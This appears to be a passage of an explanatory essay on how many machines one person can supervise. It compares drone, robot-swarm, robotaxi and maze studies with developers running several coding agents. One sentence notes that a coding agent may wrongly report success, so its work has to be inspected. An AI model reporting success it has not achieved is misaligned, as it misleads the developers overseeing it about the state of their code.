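The three types of robot had the same controls. The simplest stopped when it hit an obstacle, the second bounced off and kept trying, and the most capable planned a route around obstacles it could sense nearby. The researchers also ran some races with fewer obstacles and some with a lower-resolution display that made people scroll to see the whole maze.

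| Type of robot | Average number moving | With fewer obstacles | With scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans around obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

People could keep more robots moving when the robots were more capable, because each could run longer between commands. An easier maze helped for the same reason. The worse display reduced the number of moving robots by 16% to 23%, even though the robots hadn't changed.

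By the same measure, METR's heaviest Claude Code user had a fan-out closer to 2.32, the average number of agents he had working at once, than to the ten or more terminals he had open. But METR wasn't testing his limit, and he may not have been trying to keep every session busy.

Olsen and Wood first tried to predict fan-out from how long a robot could run before it reached its goal or got stuck, but their predictions were too high. People often redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end. They also gave robots shorter trips than the robots could handle, because they didn't trust them to get around obstacles. Similarly, an agent that can work alone for two hours has a two-hour neglect time only if its developer is willing to leave it alone that long.

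### Four drones and the problems nobody noticed

Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of waiting in a simulated military mission. Twelve people, most of them with military and flying experience, each supervised four drones attacking air defenses. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves, but the operators had to change them when something unexpected happened. Each person completed a 30-minute session with 7 such events and another with 13.

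Operators took an average of 82 seconds to deal with a problem after selecting the drone. Drones waited in a queue for an average of 35 seconds. The longest delay, at 264 seconds, occurred when a drone needed help and its operator was free but hadn't noticed. Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, while others let a drone fly into a dangerous area.

These unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the total delay in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including waiting lowered Cummings and Mitchell's estimate of how many drones a person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave.

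The 36% reduction occurred with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The operators had less to do, but they still missed problems that required a change of plan. Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell also warn against applying them to other kinds of work.

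### One person and more than a hundred robots

Much larger numbers come from OFFSET, a program run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. Its teams tested swarms of drones and ground robots in mock towns used for urban combat training. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can.

In their final exercise, in November 2021, one commander at a time directed the swarm using a virtual reality model of the town. The commander could order a search of a building without choosing the robots. A program selected nearby robots with suitable cameras, and the robots planned their own routes and could replace one another when batteries ran low. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback who selects a play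 and makes small adjustments.

Sensors and software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% indicated overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. Adams says the commanders crossed the overload threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time, and still completed their missions.

Both commanders had helped develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week, so they were far from typical operators. The team also prepared mission plans before the exercise and tested them in simulation. During the exercise, other people changed the drones' batteries, and someone walked through the launch area with a device that reactivated "neutralized" drones.

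Another OFFSET team, from the defense company Northrop Grumman, had one person control 174 vehicles that month. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that 84 were in the air and 90 on the ground. The team's system also let the operator command groups instead of individual vehicles.

These commanders worked more like people using an orchestrator than people steering a hundred coding sessions. One picture of the interface that Adams and colleagues used shows six groups of robots starting a mission. A commander who directs six groups has six things to track at that level, even if the groups contain a hundred robots. The fan-out formula assumes that each robot needs its own share of the operator's time, so it doesn't apply directly here. The OFFSET results make the reports of dozens of coding agents more believable, but only for work that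 software can divide and coordinate.

### Forty-three robotaxis per assistant

Robotaxis provide a commercial example. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per person.

Waymo's remote assistance staff respond when a car's software requests information, giving advice that the software can use or reject. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. A specialized team handles more complex work, such as coordinating with emergency services and following procedures after a collision. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that some US staff could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but that this had happened only in training.

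The ratio of 43 is not a measured fan-out, because some of the cars are presumably parked or charging at any moment and Waymo doesn't say how busy its staff are. But with 70 people on duty at all times, the staff work 11,760 hours a week. That is less than two minutes for each of the more than 400,000 weekly rides, including any time spent waiting for requests. A developer who reads every change will usually need more time than that per task.

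Waymo's staff also don't monitor fixed sets of vehicles, so a request can presumably go to whoever is free. A developer working alone has nobody to take a second question while they're busy with the first, and a colleague who stepped in would need to learn what the agent was building before they could answer.

Other robotaxi companies may need more people. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven autonomous vehicle companies about remote assistance, including how often people intervene. It reported in March that safety practices varied considerably and that the companies were not very open about them.

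### Problems that robots and coding agents share

Queues form in both kinds of work, even when the supervisor has plenty of time overall. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning to handle objects would need between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. The estimate comes from measurements of a single robot and doesn't cover how long the robots would wait if several needed help at once. If three coding agents stop at ten o'clock and each needs five minutes of attention, the third waits until ten past, even if the developer has nothing to do for the rest of the hour.

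The problems the drone operators failed to notice resemble the questions and errors that Long and colleagues' interviewees missed. Cummings and Mitchell point out that people can lose track when they have too little to do as well as when they have too much. Longer agent runs may therefore reduce interruptions without making developers better at noticing when something has gone wrong.

Switching between machines also takes effort, especially when the machines are doing different things. Olsen and Goodrich consider a mixture of robot types a serious problem, because the operator has to remember both what each robot was doing and what it can do. The basic fan-out formula assumes similar robots doing similar work. Willison's six plugin upgrades fit that assumption much better than his four separate problems did.

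Researchers have also tried to reduce these problems with better displays. Olsen and Goodrich compare the operator to a guard watching security cameras. A guard whose screen shows each camera in turn could miss a fast intruder, while a screen that switches to any camera detecting movement would keep showing trees during a windstorm. A dashboard for coding agents could similarly keep bringing up an agent with trivial questions while another builds the wrong feature unnoticed.

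Even if the software chooses the right robot, the operator still has to understand what the robot is doing. Olsen and Goodrich warn that this may take longer when the operator doesn't know why the software chose that robot. ParallelPilot's dashboard had a similar limitation. It helped developers notice agents, but it didn't make the developers feel significantly more in control.

One display in the drone experiment highlighted periods when several drones would need attention and suggested moving some of the attacks to other times. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and the queues grew longer. A developer could make the same mistake by improving an orchestrator instead of checking what the agents have built.

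### Four differences that change the number

Code tasks often depend on one another, which usually lowers the number of agents a developer can manage. Taranta and colleagues describe two robots pushing the corners of a box, where the operator has to switch back and forth between them to keep it straight. When robots have to coordinate like this, the operator's effort can grow faster than the number of robots. Coding agents that change connected parts of a program create the same kind of work.

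Dependence doesn't always make supervision harder, though. In one of Crandall and colleagues' experiments, 24 people each guided three robots through simulated mazes, and any robot could collect any target. In the most difficult mazes, people who had to guide their robots from junction to junction finished faster than the formula predicted. They left robots in different areas and used whichever was closest to a new target. Developers can sometimes do something similar by giving each agent its own part of the program, but the finished parts still have to work together.

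**An idle coding agent is rarely dangerous, so a developer can have more sessions open.** A drone that needs help may fly into danger, and a stopped robotaxi may block traffic. A coding agent waiting for an answer usually finishes later, although an agent that is still running could damage files.

The formula with waiting time can therefore be too strict for coding. Suppose the five minutes in the second row of the illustration are all harmless waiting. Each agent then works for 20 minutes, waits for five and needs the developer's attention for five. Since each session takes only five minutes of the developer's time in every 30, the developer could have six sessions open instead of three. But the developer can still handle only twelve requests an hour, so six sessions would produce no more than five that never waited. If the developer spends the five minutes recalling each task instead, the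 limit is still three.

**Somebody has to inspect finished code.** This lowers the number of agents one developer can supervise, and probably matters most to developers who read every change. In Olsen and Wood's maze, a target counted as soon as a robot touched it. The simulated drones could check the damage after an attack if the operator had scheduled it. A developer has to add review time to the interaction time. In the illustration, adding ten minutes of review per result reduced fan-out from five to about two.

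The formula assumes that a supervisor can see when a machine needs attention, but a coding agent may wrongly report success, so the supervisor also needs to inspect its work.

**Developers can choose how much work to take on.** This lets them manage more agents, because they can keep less attention in reserve for a sudden increase in work. A developer can start five agents on a quiet morning, then wait until they finish before starting more. The drone operators had to supervise all four drones throughout the session. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) considers an even less predictable situation, in which robots join or leave a swarm and the operator's workload changes abruptly.

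People don't always use that freedom well. Developers can feel that they are wasting an idle agent, so they give it another task. The formula also has no term for fatigue. Cummings and Mitchell tested people for two half-hour sessions, while developers may supervise agents all day. A number of agents that is comfortable in the morning may be too high by the afternoon.
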